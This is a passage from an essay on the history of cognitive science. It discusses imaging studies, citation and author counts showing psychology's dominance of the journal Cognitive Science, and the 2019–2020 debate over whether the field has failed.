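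In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues used PET to compare the verb task before and after practice, with noun repetition as the control. At first, areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, the anterior cingulate and the right side of the cerebellum were more active when people gave verbs than when they repeated the nouns. After a short period of practice, this difference had largely gone. A faster search might also need less blood, but speed alone less easily explains why activity changed in other areas too, so the result favours recall over a faster search.

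This experiment worked because it tested a prediction about whether two tasks would use the same brain areas, whichever areas those were, so Fodor's question about location does not apply. The scans still depended on psychology, since someone had to think of the two explanations and work out where they differed. The experiment also shows a weakness of the subtraction method, because subtracting the same control from the same verb task gives a different result depending on how often the volunteer has done the task.

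Researchers have since built psychological theory into the analysis. In model-based fMRI, they fit a model to a person's choices and look for brain areas whose activity follows one of the model's internal quantities. In a simple model of learning, for example, a player who expects six points and gets ten has a surprise of four and raises the next expectation. Two models may predict nearly the same choices but imply different surprises from trial to trial, so a scan can help researchers choose between them. The choice is only as good as the models the researcher thought to include. Scans may also fail to separate the candidates, as happened when language models without Centaur's psychological training also matched brain activity well.

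Gazzaniga's neglect patients are another case in which brain damage informed a theory of the mind. Coltheart would have had little reason to reject this case, since he had spent much of his career studying patients with brain injuries and his complaint was about what imaging had added.

### A more physiological literature?

Carollo, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *The cognitive (r)evolution*, used citations to look for the influence of neuroscience. They searched the Scopus database for English-language documents with "cognitive science" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 13,414 from 1977 to September 2021 and, in a second search, 12,337 from 2000 to December 2021. In each sample they grouped works that later documents had cited together. They reported that the nine main clusters in the sample from 1977 emphasised language and cognitive theories, while the eight in the sample from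 2000 emphasised physiological approaches more, which they attributed to better ways of measuring the brain and body.

The clusters support this only weakly. Only one of the eight from the 2000s is clearly about the brain, and it contains 9 of their 167 works. Its subject is mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Carollo and colleagues also counted embodied cognition as physiological, but much of that literature is philosophy, and some of it was written to argue against explaining the mind by the brain alone. They also found that themes from psychology, linguistics and computer science recurred more often than those from neuroscience.

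The two samples are also hard to compare. Most of the documents in the full sample date from after 2000, but the average dates of the works in its main clusters range from 1977 to 1988. Some of these clusters consist mostly of works cited by one article. One article cited 90 of the 107 works in the cluster on how people explain one another's behaviour, and another cited all 97 in the cluster on language and mind. In the 2000s sample, no leading article cited more than six works in its cluster. Some of the change in emphasis may therefore come from a few long reference lists of the 1980s.

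The search term is a more basic limit, because articles labelled only as cognitive neuroscience would not appear in either sample. The study could therefore easily miss the growth of a separate field. It was published in December 2025, but its data end in 2021.

### Where "absorbed" fits

Attention is the clearest example of a topic that psychologists and neuroscientists came to study together. *Can We Talk?* (Bruer, 2009) used co-citations of 28 leading attention researchers between 1985 and 2005 to trace how a cognitive neuroscience of attention emerged from cognitive psychology, single-neuron research, studies of brain-damaged patients and scalp recordings of electrical activity. Bruer worked for the McDonnell Foundation, which had funded much of this work, and he chose authors who were already prominent in the 1980s, so his study is a poor guide to topics where the fields did not merge.

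Memory is probably a second example. Psychologists now distinguish several kinds of memory partly because of patients such as Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after an operation in 1953. Over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though each time he did not remember having tried it before. A theory with a single store for everything a person learns cannot easily explain this.

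These topics suited the new methods. A volunteer lying still in a scanner can detect a flash or recognise a word hundreds of times, and psychologists had been refining such tasks since the 1950s. Even on these topics, it is doubtful that either neuroscience or psychology absorbed the other. *Mapping the semantic structure of cognitive neuroscience* (2014) describes the discipline as linking the biological systems studied by neuroscientists to the processes studied by psychologists, which makes the psychologists' concepts half of the subject. Petrovich and Viola (2022), in *The “cognitive neuroscience revolution” is not a (Kuhnian) revolution*, tested Boone and Piccinini's claim with citation data and argued that one paradigm had not replaced another.

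The rest of cognitive science was much less affected. In 2005, authors listed neuroscience as a keyword for 10 per cent of the manuscripts they submitted to *Cognitive Science*, and psychology for 51 per cent, according to *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*. Neuroscientists had their own journals by then, so one would expect a low figure whether they were ignoring cognitive science or outgrowing it. Either way, the journal continued largely without them.

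Linguists can still write a grammar without a scanner, and most do. Scans also could not replace Hutchins's study of navigation. A neuroscientist could scan every member of the navy crew and learn how each of them reads a number or holds it in mind, but would still have to watch them work together to find out how they worked out the ship's position.

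## Measuring which disciplines take part, 1998 to 2026

By the 1990s AI researchers, linguists and neuroscientists all had their own societies and journals, and it was no longer clear who still took part in cognitive science. Christian Schunn, Kevin Crowley and Takeshi Okada tried to find out in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (1998) by examining the journal *Cognitive Science* and the society's annual conference. Most later researchers have used one or both of these sources, so the figures run from the 1970s to the 2020s, but they leave out linguists who study the mind but publish only in linguistics journals.

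### Authors and submissions

Schunn, Crowley and Okada recorded the first author's department for 221 articles from 1977–81, 1984–88 and 1991–95. Psychologists and computer scientists wrote most of the articles in every period. Only the share written by people in cognitive science departments changed significantly, and it was 18 per cent in 1991–95. By 1996 the world had at least 47 departments and institutes of cognitive science. The three researchers extended the count to 2002 in a later chapter, *Cognitive Science: Interdisciplinarity Now and Then*. Computer scientists wrote 41 per cent of the articles in the first period, and psychologists wrote 64 per cent in 2002, though that figure covers a single year. Philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists averaged less than 5 per cent each, and no first author came from an anthropology department.

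A department is a rough guide to what someone knows, so the researchers also asked authors at the 1994 and 1995 conferences about their training. Training matched department in 80 per cent of the cases that could be compared. Of the authors who worked in cognitive science departments, 68 per cent had trained as psychologists, 21 per cent as computer scientists and 5 per cent as linguists. If the same was true of the journal, where 18 per cent of authors worked in such departments, then psychologists in those departments made up about 12 per cent of all its authors. The new departments had mostly hired from the two disciplines that were already dominant, so counting departments makes the journal look more varied than it was.

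Gentner counted all the authors in the first two issues of 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008. Psychologists rose from about a quarter of them to over half, and she made what she called a gloomy prediction that they would take over completely by 2038. Four small samples are a weak basis for that forecast. For most of this period an issue contained three to five articles, so one paper by four psychologists could noticeably change a year's result.

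Cooper used the journal's records of submissions from August 2002 on, in which authors list their paper's fields. As Gentner reports Cooper's results, psychology fell slightly, from 78.0 per cent of submissions in 2002–06 to 70.7 per cent in 2015–19. AI and computer science fell much further, from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent. Linguistics rose from 21.3 to 25.2 per cent, but much of the gain was in psycholinguistics, which one could equally count as psychology. Philosophy and anthropology fell from already low levels.

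These percentages add up to more than 100 because authors can list several fields. Psychology, linguistics and AI total 124.6 per cent in the earlier period and 107.5 per cent in the later one. The drop may mean that authors combined fields less often, although the totals leave out neuroscience and education.

Cooper's figure of 78 per cent for psychology in 2002–06 is hard to reconcile with the 51 per cent that Robert Goldstone and Loet Leydesdorff gave for 2005 in *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*. Both figures come from what authors entered when they submitted papers to the same journal. If the number of submissions was about the same each year, psychology would have had to average about 85 per cent in the other four years. That seems unlikely, so Cooper probably classified the entries differently from Goldstone and Leydesdorff.

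Abburu and Mukherjee (2024) made the largest recent count, in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*. They collected 9,386 articles published between 2012 and 2022 in the journals *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* and the society's conference proceedings. Psychology departments supplied 57 per cent of the first authors in the two journals and 50 per cent in the proceedings. The figure for *Psychological Science*, a journal not presented as interdisciplinary, was 59 per cent. Computer scientists and linguists each contributed about a tenth of the work in *Cognitive Science* and the proceedings. If anything, this method undercounts psychologists, because it does not count a department of "psychological and brain sciences" as psychology.

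| Years | What the researchers counted | Psychology's share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | All authors in two issues | about 25 | Gentner |
| 2002 | First authors' departments | 64 | Schunn, Crowley and Okada |
| 2002–06 | Fields listed on submissions | 78.0 | Cooper |
| 2005 | Keywords on submissions | 51 | Goldstone and Leydesdorff |
| 2008 | All authors in two issues | over 50 | Gentner |
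| 2012–22 | First authors' departments, two journals | 57 | Abburu and Mukherjee |
| 2012–22 | First authors' departments, conference | 50 | Abburu and Mukherjee |
| 2015–19 | Fields listed on submissions | 70.7 | Cooper |

Psychology's share clearly rose between the 1970s and about 2002. Since then, counts have ranged from about half to 78 per cent, depending partly on how researchers classify people and papers. They show little sign of the continued rise that Gentner feared.

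The submissions also suggest that most of the imbalance exists before anyone reviews a paper. If reviewers were rejecting good papers from other disciplines, psychology should have a larger share of the published articles than of the submissions. Its share of submissions is at least as large, although the comparison is rough because authors chose the fields in one case and researchers classified departments in the other. Gentner's complaint that reviewers insist on experiments could still be right, since people who expect a rejection may not submit.

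### From shares to diversity

Psychology's share alone does not tell us how the other authors are divided. A common measure of diversity is the chance that two authors picked at random come from different disciplines. If a discipline has share *p* of the authors, the chance that both come from it is *p*², so

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

With four disciplines of equal size, each squared share is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The four squares add up to 0.25, so the diversity is 0.75. If psychology has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the squares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52, so the diversity is 0.48. Two authors picked at random from this second field are slightly more likely than not to share a discipline, and the shared discipline is nearly always psychology.

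The result depends on how one draws the boundaries between disciplines. Suppose one of the 10 per cent groups is made up of psycholinguists, and a second researcher counts them as psychologists. The shares become 80, 10 and 10, and the diversity falls to 0.34, although nobody has changed what they work on. The measure also does not capture integration, since four equal groups would score 0.75 even if they ignored one another.

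### What the articles cite

Citations are better evidence of whether people read outside their discipline. Schunn, Crowley and Okada classified 5,349 references from nine years of the journal. In their later chapter, they report that psychology received an average of 37 per cent of the citations and computer science 25 per cent. Linguistics received 12 per cent, although linguists were only 2 per cent of the first authors, so cognitive scientists were evidently reading linguists who did not write for the journal. Philosophy, neuroscience, anthropology and education each averaged less than 3 per cent of the citations.

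The researchers then measured how many articles drew on more than one discipline, using two thresholds. The strict test counted a discipline if it supplied at least 25 per cent of an article's references, and the lenient test counted it at 5 per cent. For an article with 40 references, that means ten references or two. Slightly fewer than half of the articles drew on more than one discipline by the strict test, and almost all did by the lenient one. Neither proportion changed over the journal's history. The strict test is probably closer to what people mean by multidisciplinary work, because an article may include two references to a discipline only as a courtesy, though a single borrowed idea can matter more than ten routine citations.

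It is also debatable whether every article needs to draw on several disciplines. According to Abburu and Mukherjee, Barbara Von Eckardt distinguished in 2001 between a local sense of "multidisciplinary", which applies to individual papers or scientists, and a global sense, which applies to the field as a whole. If fifty linguists and fifty psychologists each write a paper that cites only their own discipline, the field is multidisciplinary even though no single paper is. Von Eckardt preferred the global sense. Her measure, as Goldstone and Leydesdorff describe it, was the number of disciplines that actively engage in cognitive science research. By that standard, a purely linguistic paper adds to the field's variety, whereas Schunn, Crowley and Okada would count it as work within one discipline.

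Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, later studied the references in *Cognitive Science*, which Goldstone had edited. They took 904 items published between 1980 and 2011 and concentrated on the 218 journals, conferences and books that those items cited more than 20 times. They used factor analysis to find groups of journals that the same articles tend to cite. Each journal has a loading on each group, from −1 to 1, which measures how closely it follows the group's pattern.

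In 1985–88, *Cognitive Science* had negative loadings on both experimental psychology and formal linguistics. In 1995–98 it had positive loadings on four of the five groups (language, child development, cognitive psychology, and computation and philosophy). By 2005–08 its highest loading was on cognitive psychology. Leydesdorff and Goldstone concluded that researchers had built an interdisciplinary space in the 1980s and developed it in the 1990s, and that cognitive psychology had largely reabsorbed it in the 2000s.

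The loadings behind this account are small. The loading on cognitive psychology was 0.21, which, when squared, means that the group accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers also reported that their groupings changed with their settings, and that a second program produced groups they could not reconcile with the first. Their comparison with the journal *Artificial Intelligence* is more convincing. When they mapped the journals that the two journals each cited most in 2011, they found two separate groups, with only the general journal *Science* cited in both.

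### A journal between fields

A journal's references show what its authors read, and the citations it receives show who reads it. Psychologists wrote much of *Cognitive Science*, but Goldstone and Leydesdorff's citation counts for 2004 show that computer scientists were using it. Of the 1,090 citations in the journal that they could classify, half went to journals of experimental psychology and only 7 per cent to journals of AI. Of the 1,113 citations the journal received that year, 39 per cent came from journals of AI and computer science, more than from journals of cognitive psychology.

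Goldstone and Leydesdorff measured the journal's position between fields by its betweenness centrality, which is the proportion of the shortest routes between other journals in the network that pass through it. For example, suppose a network has five journals, and its only links are between two psychology journals, between two computing journals, and between the fifth journal and each of those four. The four journals form six pairs. Two pairs are linked directly, while the four pairs that combine psychology with computing connect only through the fifth journal. Its betweenness is therefore 4/6, or 67 per cent, and the others score zero. With the same links, the fifth journal would have this score even if all its authors were psychologists.

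In the real network, Goldstone and Leydesdorff linked two journals if their citation patterns were similar enough. *Cognitive Science* lay on 30.3 per cent of the shortest routes between journals. The next highest journal, *Annual Review of Psychology*, lay on 5.1 per cent, and the average was 0.61 per cent.

The gap is large, but the method favours *Cognitive Science*. The network contained only journals that had cited it in 2004, so it was bound to be connected to all of them. Goldstone and Leydesdorff acknowledged that their result depended on this selection. A network of journals that cited *Annual Review of Psychology* would probably give that journal a much higher score.

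The journal's links with other fields also changed. Leydesdorff and Schank (2008), in *Dynamic Animations of Journal Maps*, repeated the calculation for every year from 1994 to 2006. Betweenness stayed high throughout, but only the link to education research was stable. They described the link to computer science in 2004 as an exception, so the map for that year may not represent the field well. This does not mean that computer scientists read the journal only in 2004, since AI journals had already supplied 111 of its 442 citations in 1988.

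### Methods and collaborators

People from different disciplines can also work together on a single paper. When Schunn, Crowley and Okada classified the articles from 1996 and 1997 by method, 34 per cent reported only psychological experiments and 34 per cent only computer simulations. Another 17 per cent combined methods, all pairing an experiment with a simulation except for one article that paired a simulation with a linguistic analysis. No article relied on linguistic analysis or brain data alone, and only 3 per cent relied on philosophical argument.

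Most psychologists and computer scientists did not combine simulations with data from people. Schunn, Crowley and Okada checked leading journals in both disciplines and found few simulations in cognitive psychology and no experiments on people in AI. In *Cognitive Science*, the proportion of articles that used both methods almost doubled between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s. Most of the increase came from authors who simulated other researchers' published data. This is less demanding than running a new experiment, but it still tests the program against human results.

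*Is Cognitive Science Truly Interdisciplinary?*, a study of the 1994 conference, found that a significant proportion of collaborations were between disciplines, and that the partners in these shared the work more equally than partners from a single discipline did. For the 1995 conference, the same researchers sent a questionnaire to 222 people who had co-written papers, and 75 replied. They counted a collaboration as multidisciplinary only if the respondent's background differed from that of every co-author, and 57 per cent met this test. They thought this surprisingly high, because people tend to collaborate with whoever works nearby and the disciplines are often in different buildings. The figure could easily be too high, because two-thirds of those asked did not reply, and someone with a partner in another field has more reason to answer a questionnaire about such collaboration.

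Almost all these partnerships included a cognitive psychologist or a computer scientist. Cognitive psychologists were also the only group that worked more often with each other than with people from other disciplines. People in mixed teams said their co-authors suggested alternative hypotheses more often and had different research styles. But they did not rate their projects as more successful, and reviewers were no more likely to accept their work as a full paper instead of a poster (65 per cent, against 67 per cent for single-discipline teams).

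Mixed teams were hardly more likely than single-discipline teams, or people working alone, to combine experiments with simulations. Some psychologists had learned to write their own simulations, and some computer scientists to use psychological data. Counting collaborators doesn't measure this kind of integration, because it happens within one person's training.

### Faculty and courses

Núñez and colleagues used several of these measures together in 2019. As Bender describes their study, two of its four indicators were the affiliations of authors in all 1,020 articles published in the journal *Cognitive Science* since 2000, and which journals cited it and which it cited in 2000, 2007 and 2014. The other two were the disciplines in which faculty at universities that train cognitive scientists had taken their doctorates, and the courses that students there had to take.

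Psychologists were heavily overrepresented among the authors and had a strong presence among the faculty. Anthropology had almost vanished. None of the faculty who trained doctoral students had a background in it, and no programme required a course in it. Núñez and colleagues also found no consistent curriculum across universities.

Departments differed a great deal in which discipline they emphasised. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, notes that psychologists were prominent at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, linguists at Johns Hopkins and neuroscientists at Central European University. He argues that this specialisation is sensible because small departments compete for students and no department can be strong in everything.

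Bender observes that the university data concern the field's coherence, while the journal data concern its diversity. Coherence and diversity can move in opposite directions. If every department adopted the same curriculum and filled it with experimental psychology, the field would become more coherent and less diverse. Adding the four indicators together as if they measured a single decline could therefore be misleading.

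### Problems with the measurements

Núñez and colleagues analysed the citations between journals using hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar journals, treats them as one, and repeats this until it has built a single tree. Schunn's main objection is that each journal then sits on only one branch. Suppose a journal's similarity is 0.45 to psychology journals and 0.40 to linguistics journals. The method puts it with psychology, and the tree does not show the nearly equal connection to linguistics. A journal that succeeded in joining several fields should have several such connections, so a tree is a poor way to look for them.

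Schunn also reads the trees differently from Núñez and colleagues. Between 2000 and 2014, he says, *Cognitive Science*, *Cognition* and the newer *Topics in Cognitive Science* formed an increasingly distinct cluster and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. Leydesdorff and Goldstone had found *Cognitive Science* moving closer to cognitive psychology in the 2000s. Both conclusions come from citations and depend on how the journals were grouped, so I would not put much weight on either.

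The indicators are also not independent. Psychologists tend to cite the psychological literature because they know it best, so a journal with many psychologists among its authors will tend to cluster with psychology journals, whatever its articles are about. The clusters therefore partly repeat the information in the author counts.

There are also more psychologists. Bender notes that the American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association 10,000, and she estimates that psychology has ten or a hundred times as many potential contributors. If psychologists write 57 per cent of the 1,020 articles, we would expect anthropologists to write about 6 per cent (58 articles) at a ratio of ten to one, and about 0.6 per cent (6 articles) at a hundred to one. Núñez and colleagues found practically none, so the size of the disciplines cannot be the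 whole explanation, at least if the ratio is close to ten to one. Size explains the decline of computer science even less well, because AI research was growing rapidly while its share of submissions fell by half.

Leydesdorff and Goldstone suggest that one discipline can take over without anyone wanting it to. They compare cognitive science with Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulations of segregation. His simulated residents are happy in a mixed neighbourhood and move only when, for example, fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours belong to their own group. Each departure leaves the group smaller, which prompts others to leave, and the neighbourhoods end up sharply divided. A computer scientist who enjoys mixed conferences might similarly stop coming when few talks concern her work, which gives the next computer scientist less reason to come. This is only an analogy, but it fits the fall in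 AI submissions better than the sizes of the disciplines do.

Counts of journal citations are especially likely to understate anthropology's contribution, because anthropologists often publish in books. Bender's example is a 2008 article in *Cognitive Science* by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris, on how people in rural Madagascar understand death and the life of their ancestors. More than half of its 51 sources are anthropological, but only two appeared in anthropology journals, so a count of citations to those journals would put anthropology's contribution at 4 per cent. Schunn, Crowley and Okada included books, but had to leave out 39 per cent of them because they could not tell which discipline those books belonged to.

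Bender also found more variety in the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which has published themed collections of articles since 2009. She searched the titles and keywords of 442 articles from its first ten years and found 55, or 12 per cent, that concerned anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. This measure is broader than a count of anthropologists, because it includes psychologists who write about culture. Thirteen of the 42 collections included some anthropology, and the one with the most contributions was about anthropology's place in cognitive science. The journal's editors actively seek work from outside the mainstream, so Bender's figures are good evidence that anthropologists will contribute when invited, but weaker evidence about what happens when they are not.

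### Agreement on the imbalance

Despite these problems, hardly anyone who has examined the figures denies that psychologists dominate the journal and the conference. Greeno, Clancey and colleagues (1998) replied to the first of these studies in *Efforts to Encourage Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, calling its findings a situation that "naturally concerns all of us". Schunn sees no point in debating the imbalance, and Bender and Gentner both accept it, though they reject the more pessimistic conclusions of Núñez and colleagues. *A Cognitive Reformation*, another response to their article, also describes the field as dominated by cognitive psychology. The society's leadership has been unbalanced too. By 1998 every chair had been a computer scientist or a cognitive psychologist, and in 2024, according to Abburu and Mukherjee, 12 of the 16 members of the executive board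 worked in psychology departments.

Researchers disagree much more about integration. Abburu and Mukherjee compared the ten most frequent keywords in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* with those in two leading psychology journals, and found that the lists shared eight. Only computational modelling and language acquisition were unique to the cognitive science list. They concluded that the two fields study largely the same topics and differ mainly in their methods. But the top ten make up only about 6 per cent of all keywords in the cognitive science journals and 11 per cent in the psychology journals, so the overlap is weak evidence about the rest. Broad words such as "memory" and "attention" would also appear on both lists even if the articles addressed quite different questions.

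Abburu and Mukherjee cite two 2022 studies, by Alasehir and Acarturk and by Contreras Kallens, Dale and Christiansen, that found cognitive science becoming more interdisciplinary. Alasehir and Acarturk compared the similarity of documents instead of relying on their authors' departments. Their result may be consistent with the counts of authors, because the range of disciplines in a field can narrow while the work of those who remain becomes broader. For example, a psychologist who writes a simulation to test a linguist's grammar is still counted as a psychologist, even if her paper is the sort of joint work Miller had hoped for.

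## Whether a shared problem is enough to hold a field together, 2019 to 2026

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published eleven commentaries on the article in which Núñez and colleagues described cognitive science as a failure. Several commentators accepted the figures but rejected the verdict, because they judged a field's success differently. Núñez and colleagues expected its members to share a theory, while many of their critics thought a shared problem was enough.

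### A hard core and a protective belt

Núñez and colleagues took their standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He thought scientists work within a research programme, which has a "hard core" of basic claims that its members agree to keep and a "protective belt" of further assumptions around it. When an observation conflicts with a prediction, they can change those assumptions instead of immediately giving up the theory.

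Newton's theory of gravity was one of his main examples. The core consists of the laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict a planet's path, an astronomer must also assume which other bodies are pulling on it, and these assumptions belong to the belt. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and questioned whether they knew of all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Lakatos called such a change progressive because it led to a new prediction that was right.

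Mercury's orbit also differed from the predicted one, by 43 seconds of arc a century, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody found it. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if scientists keep making repairs that predict nothing new or whose predictions fail. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a theory that had a different core.

Parts of cognitive science fit this description well. Chomsky's grammar produces sentences with ten nested clauses, which no listener can follow. He and Miller kept the claim that speakers know such rules and blamed the failure on limited memory. Their repair led to the new prediction that people should understand more of these sentences with pencil and paper.

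Núñez and colleagues argued that cognitive science as a whole never had such a programme. Its core was supposed to be the claim that cognition is computation, but they said that rival schools within the field challenged that claim and to some extent refuted it, and that nobody built a strong belt around it. They saw the lack of an agreed curriculum as evidence for this view. Without a shared core, a university has no obvious way to decide what a cognitive science degree should contain, and an employer cannot know what graduates have learned.

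Whether the core survived depends on how one states it. The claim that thinking is the processing of symbols by rules lost many supporters, but Gentner argues that the wider commitment to representation and computation has stayed constant. This wider claim predicts very little. Newton's law gives the exact force between two planets, so Le Verrier could use errors in Uranus's predicted orbit to locate Neptune. The claim that the mind computes over representations doesn't predict how children will learn the past tense, since rule-based and network models both fit it. Cognitive scientists kept their core partly by making it too general to help produce the predictions that Lakatos expected of a research programme.

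Cooper objects that an entire discipline should not be judged by the standards of a research programme. This seems right, because a healthy discipline can contain rival programmes. Physicists spent much of the early nineteenth century arguing over whether light consists of waves or particles, but their disagreement did not mean that the study of light had failed.

Schunn adds that physics is an unusual science. Introductory courses in physics and chemistry mostly teach material that is more than a century old and that no school of thought disputes. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied forgetting in 1880, but cognitive psychologists still disagree about whether its main cause is the decay of memories over time or interference between them. Schunn thinks a standard that required a shared curriculum or typical content might exclude most of psychology. Yet Bender points out that Núñez and colleagues had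 counted psychology among the mature fields they compared with cognitive science. She also doubts that biologists picked at random would agree about their questions and methods much more than cognitive scientists do, though nobody in this debate tested that.

### What the founders wanted

According to Núñez and colleagues, the founders of cognitive science meant it to have a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories. Gentner asked Donald Norman and Allan Collins, two of the founders of the society and the journal, whether that had been the aim.

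Norman replied that he had never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition. He thought no discipline had a single view of its subject, including physics and chemistry. Cognitive science had to cover everything from the nervous system to the role of culture in metaphor, and he could not imagine one theory that would unite them. Collins said he had not thought about the question and doubted that Norman or Roger Schank had either. They had noticed that AI, psychology and computational linguistics dealt with related issues, and wanted a journal about the theoretical connections between them.

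This testimony is first-hand, but Norman and Collins gave it forty years later. Gentner had also sent them the critical article with her question, so they knew which answer would defend the field they had founded. The editorial that Collins wrote for the journal's first issue, quoted in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science* (Coltheart, 2023), is better evidence because it dates from the time. Collins warned that the editors would be biased against even excellent descriptions of intelligent systems if they gave no insight into human processing, and would probably reject work that belonged to only one established discipline. He did not ask contributors to accept a common theory, which supports his later account. But he did want each article to connect disciplines, which would not be necessary in a loose federation.

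Miller hoped for more than a shared problem. The single objective in the 1978 Sloan report, which he co-edited, leaves open what the mind's capacities are, but it also assumes a theory, that the mind represents and computes. In 2003 Miller wrote that he still could not resist the "original dream" of a unified science, though he had come to prefer the plural name "cognitive sciences". He was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and the report was meant to persuade a funder, but the two accounts agree. *A Cognitive Reformation* likewise describes a field that started out multidisciplinary with the goal of becoming interdisciplinary.

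The founders evidently wanted different things. Núñez and colleagues are right about Miller's aims but wrong about Norman's. Cooper claims only that many early researchers never intended to build a unified field, and the evidence supports him. The founders' aims matter less than both sides suggest. They are relevant to whether "failed" is the right word, but a student choosing a degree in 2026 needs to know what the field offers now.

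### Six languages and several traditions

Gentner compares cognitive science to a group of people who speak six languages and are trying to solve a common problem. They are unlikely to develop a new language that combines all six. Instead, each person learns one or two of the others, and the most productive conversations involve two languages, or three at most. Nobody can predict which conversations will succeed, but occasionally one leads to a new subfield. People can also learn from disagreement, because they may discover that a neighbouring field assumes the opposite of what they had taken for granted.

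This describes the field's best work more accurately than the idea of a single core does. Berko combined linguistics with psychology, and Schank and Abelson combined psychology with AI. Gentner thinks that if cognitive scientists had settled on a fixed theory early, they would have missed connectionism, as well as the study of cognition in animals and developing children, which early discussions hardly covered.

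However, people have more reason to learn another language when more people speak it. Suppose the group has 60 psychologists and eight people from each of the other five disciplines. A linguist who learns the language of psychology can talk to 60 more people, while a psychologist who puts the same effort into learning the language of linguistics can talk to only eight more, and she already has 59 colleagues who speak her own. If everyone responds to these incentives, the linguists will learn the language of psychology, and most of the psychologists won't learn another discipline's language.

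Gentner says that dominance by one discipline threatens the field but pluralism does not. A common problem does nothing to prevent such dominance, so she also asks reviewers and conference organisers to favour variety. The journal's editors have since moved in this direction. Rick Dale shared the concern about psychology's position, so when he became chief editor in 2021 he announced that two philosophers and two anthropologists would join the editorial board, along with specialists in neuroscience and applied cognition. Coltheart quotes the announcement as an example of the dismay, which he does not share.

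Cooper instead sees cognitive science as containing several research traditions, a term from the philosopher Larry Laudan. Members of a tradition share general assumptions about what exists in their subject and how to study it. Their theories may contradict one another, and even the tradition's basic assumptions may gradually change, which Lakatos did not allow for a hard core. Laudan judged a tradition by how well it solved problems. Rosenbloom and Forbus suggest treating computation as a tradition within cognitive science, much as evolutionary theory is a tradition within biology. Computation would remain a major influence, but people in the field could question it. They argue that it is better to define a field by the phenomena people study than by their methods or hypotheses, which may go out of date. Physics, for example, is still the same field even though physicists have changed both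 many times.

The argument over the past tense fits this account. Rule theorists and connectionists belonged to different traditions, but they had to read one another's work because both were trying to explain the same children's errors. Other traditions have no such link. Someone who studies how sailors navigate and someone who studies verb endings may both be investigating cognition, but if either left the field, the other might not notice. Cooper's account explains how a field can do without a common theory, but not why all these traditions should belong to one field.

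Bender answers that several approaches may each explain part of one phenomenon, such as finger counting. A raised finger represents a number. People also use the hand to keep track of the count, so part of the work takes place outside the head, and the number of fingers on a hand can affect how people group numbers. A full account would need research on representation, distributed cognition and embodied cognition. She suggests that cognitive science should resemble a family, whose members share various features but have no single feature in common. Her proposal works for finger counting because the same action has all three aspects. For other subjects, someone would first have to show that each approach is incomplete without the others.

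### Varied departments and signs of health

If cognitive science has no core, its departments have to choose what to teach. Schunn thinks they are right to specialise, partly because their members' views affect which disciplines they work best with. Psychologists who think that much of the mind is innate have more in common with linguists, while those who emphasise learning have more in common with computer scientists. Schunn expects departments to become more alike as their parent disciplines settle such questions.

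He also compares identical departments to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. If every department relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would damage them all.

This is a good defence of variety in research, but Núñez and colleagues also asked about degrees. A cognitive science graduate whose department specialises in linguistics may be unable to judge a paper by one whose department specialises in neuroscience. Departments would differ whether their members had adapted sensibly to local conditions or could not agree on what the subject was, so we can't tell from the variety alone which happened. A small set of courses that all departments required would favour Schunn's explanation, but Núñez and colleagues found no such set.

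Rosenbloom and Forbus think it would be foolish to train every student as an expert in every discipline. They say students usually become expert in the methods of one discipline and gain a working knowledge of others, which prepares them to join mixed teams. This could provide a modest common standard, as long as the other disciplines are not always branches of the student's own.

Other commentators thought the field was doing well. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, described it as thriving in research and education, and said the criteria behind the negative verdict did not reflect its true nature. French (2019), in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, called it "alive and well" but agreed that it had not followed the path its founders expected. In a passage that Coltheart quotes, French says its basic principle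 today is that researchers from different fields, which he does not specify, talk to one another about the mechanisms behind cognition.

By French's definition the field could hardly fail, since a few such conversations would be enough. Núñez and colleagues agree that the study of the mind is going well, calling it "exploding and exciting", but they think it has left the cognitive revolution behind. To answer them, a defender of the field would need to show that cooperation between disciplines still contributes to this success.

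Coltheart provides some evidence of this, although he was making a different argument. He read all 131 papers in the 2021 volume of *Cognitive Science* rather than counting authors or citations. He judged that 77 (59 per cent) drew on the literature of at least two disciplines and 54 on only one, though he admits that another reader might reach slightly different numbers. The majority is reasonable evidence that cooperation continues. But Collins had warned that the editors would probably reject work belonging to one discipline, and such work made up about two-fifths of the papers in that volume.

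*Becoming cognitive science* is more cautious than the other defences. It sees the field's variety of methods and perspectives as a strength, and denies that a lively field must resemble a traditional discipline. It also describes the field as fragile and perhaps inherently unstable, because psychology might absorb it. This mixed assessment fits the evidence better than calling the field either failed or thriving.

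### The reply of 2020

In *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020), Núñez and colleagues answered the commentaries. They said their argument depended on the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, restated their evidence, and suggested it might be time to reconsider the field's goals.

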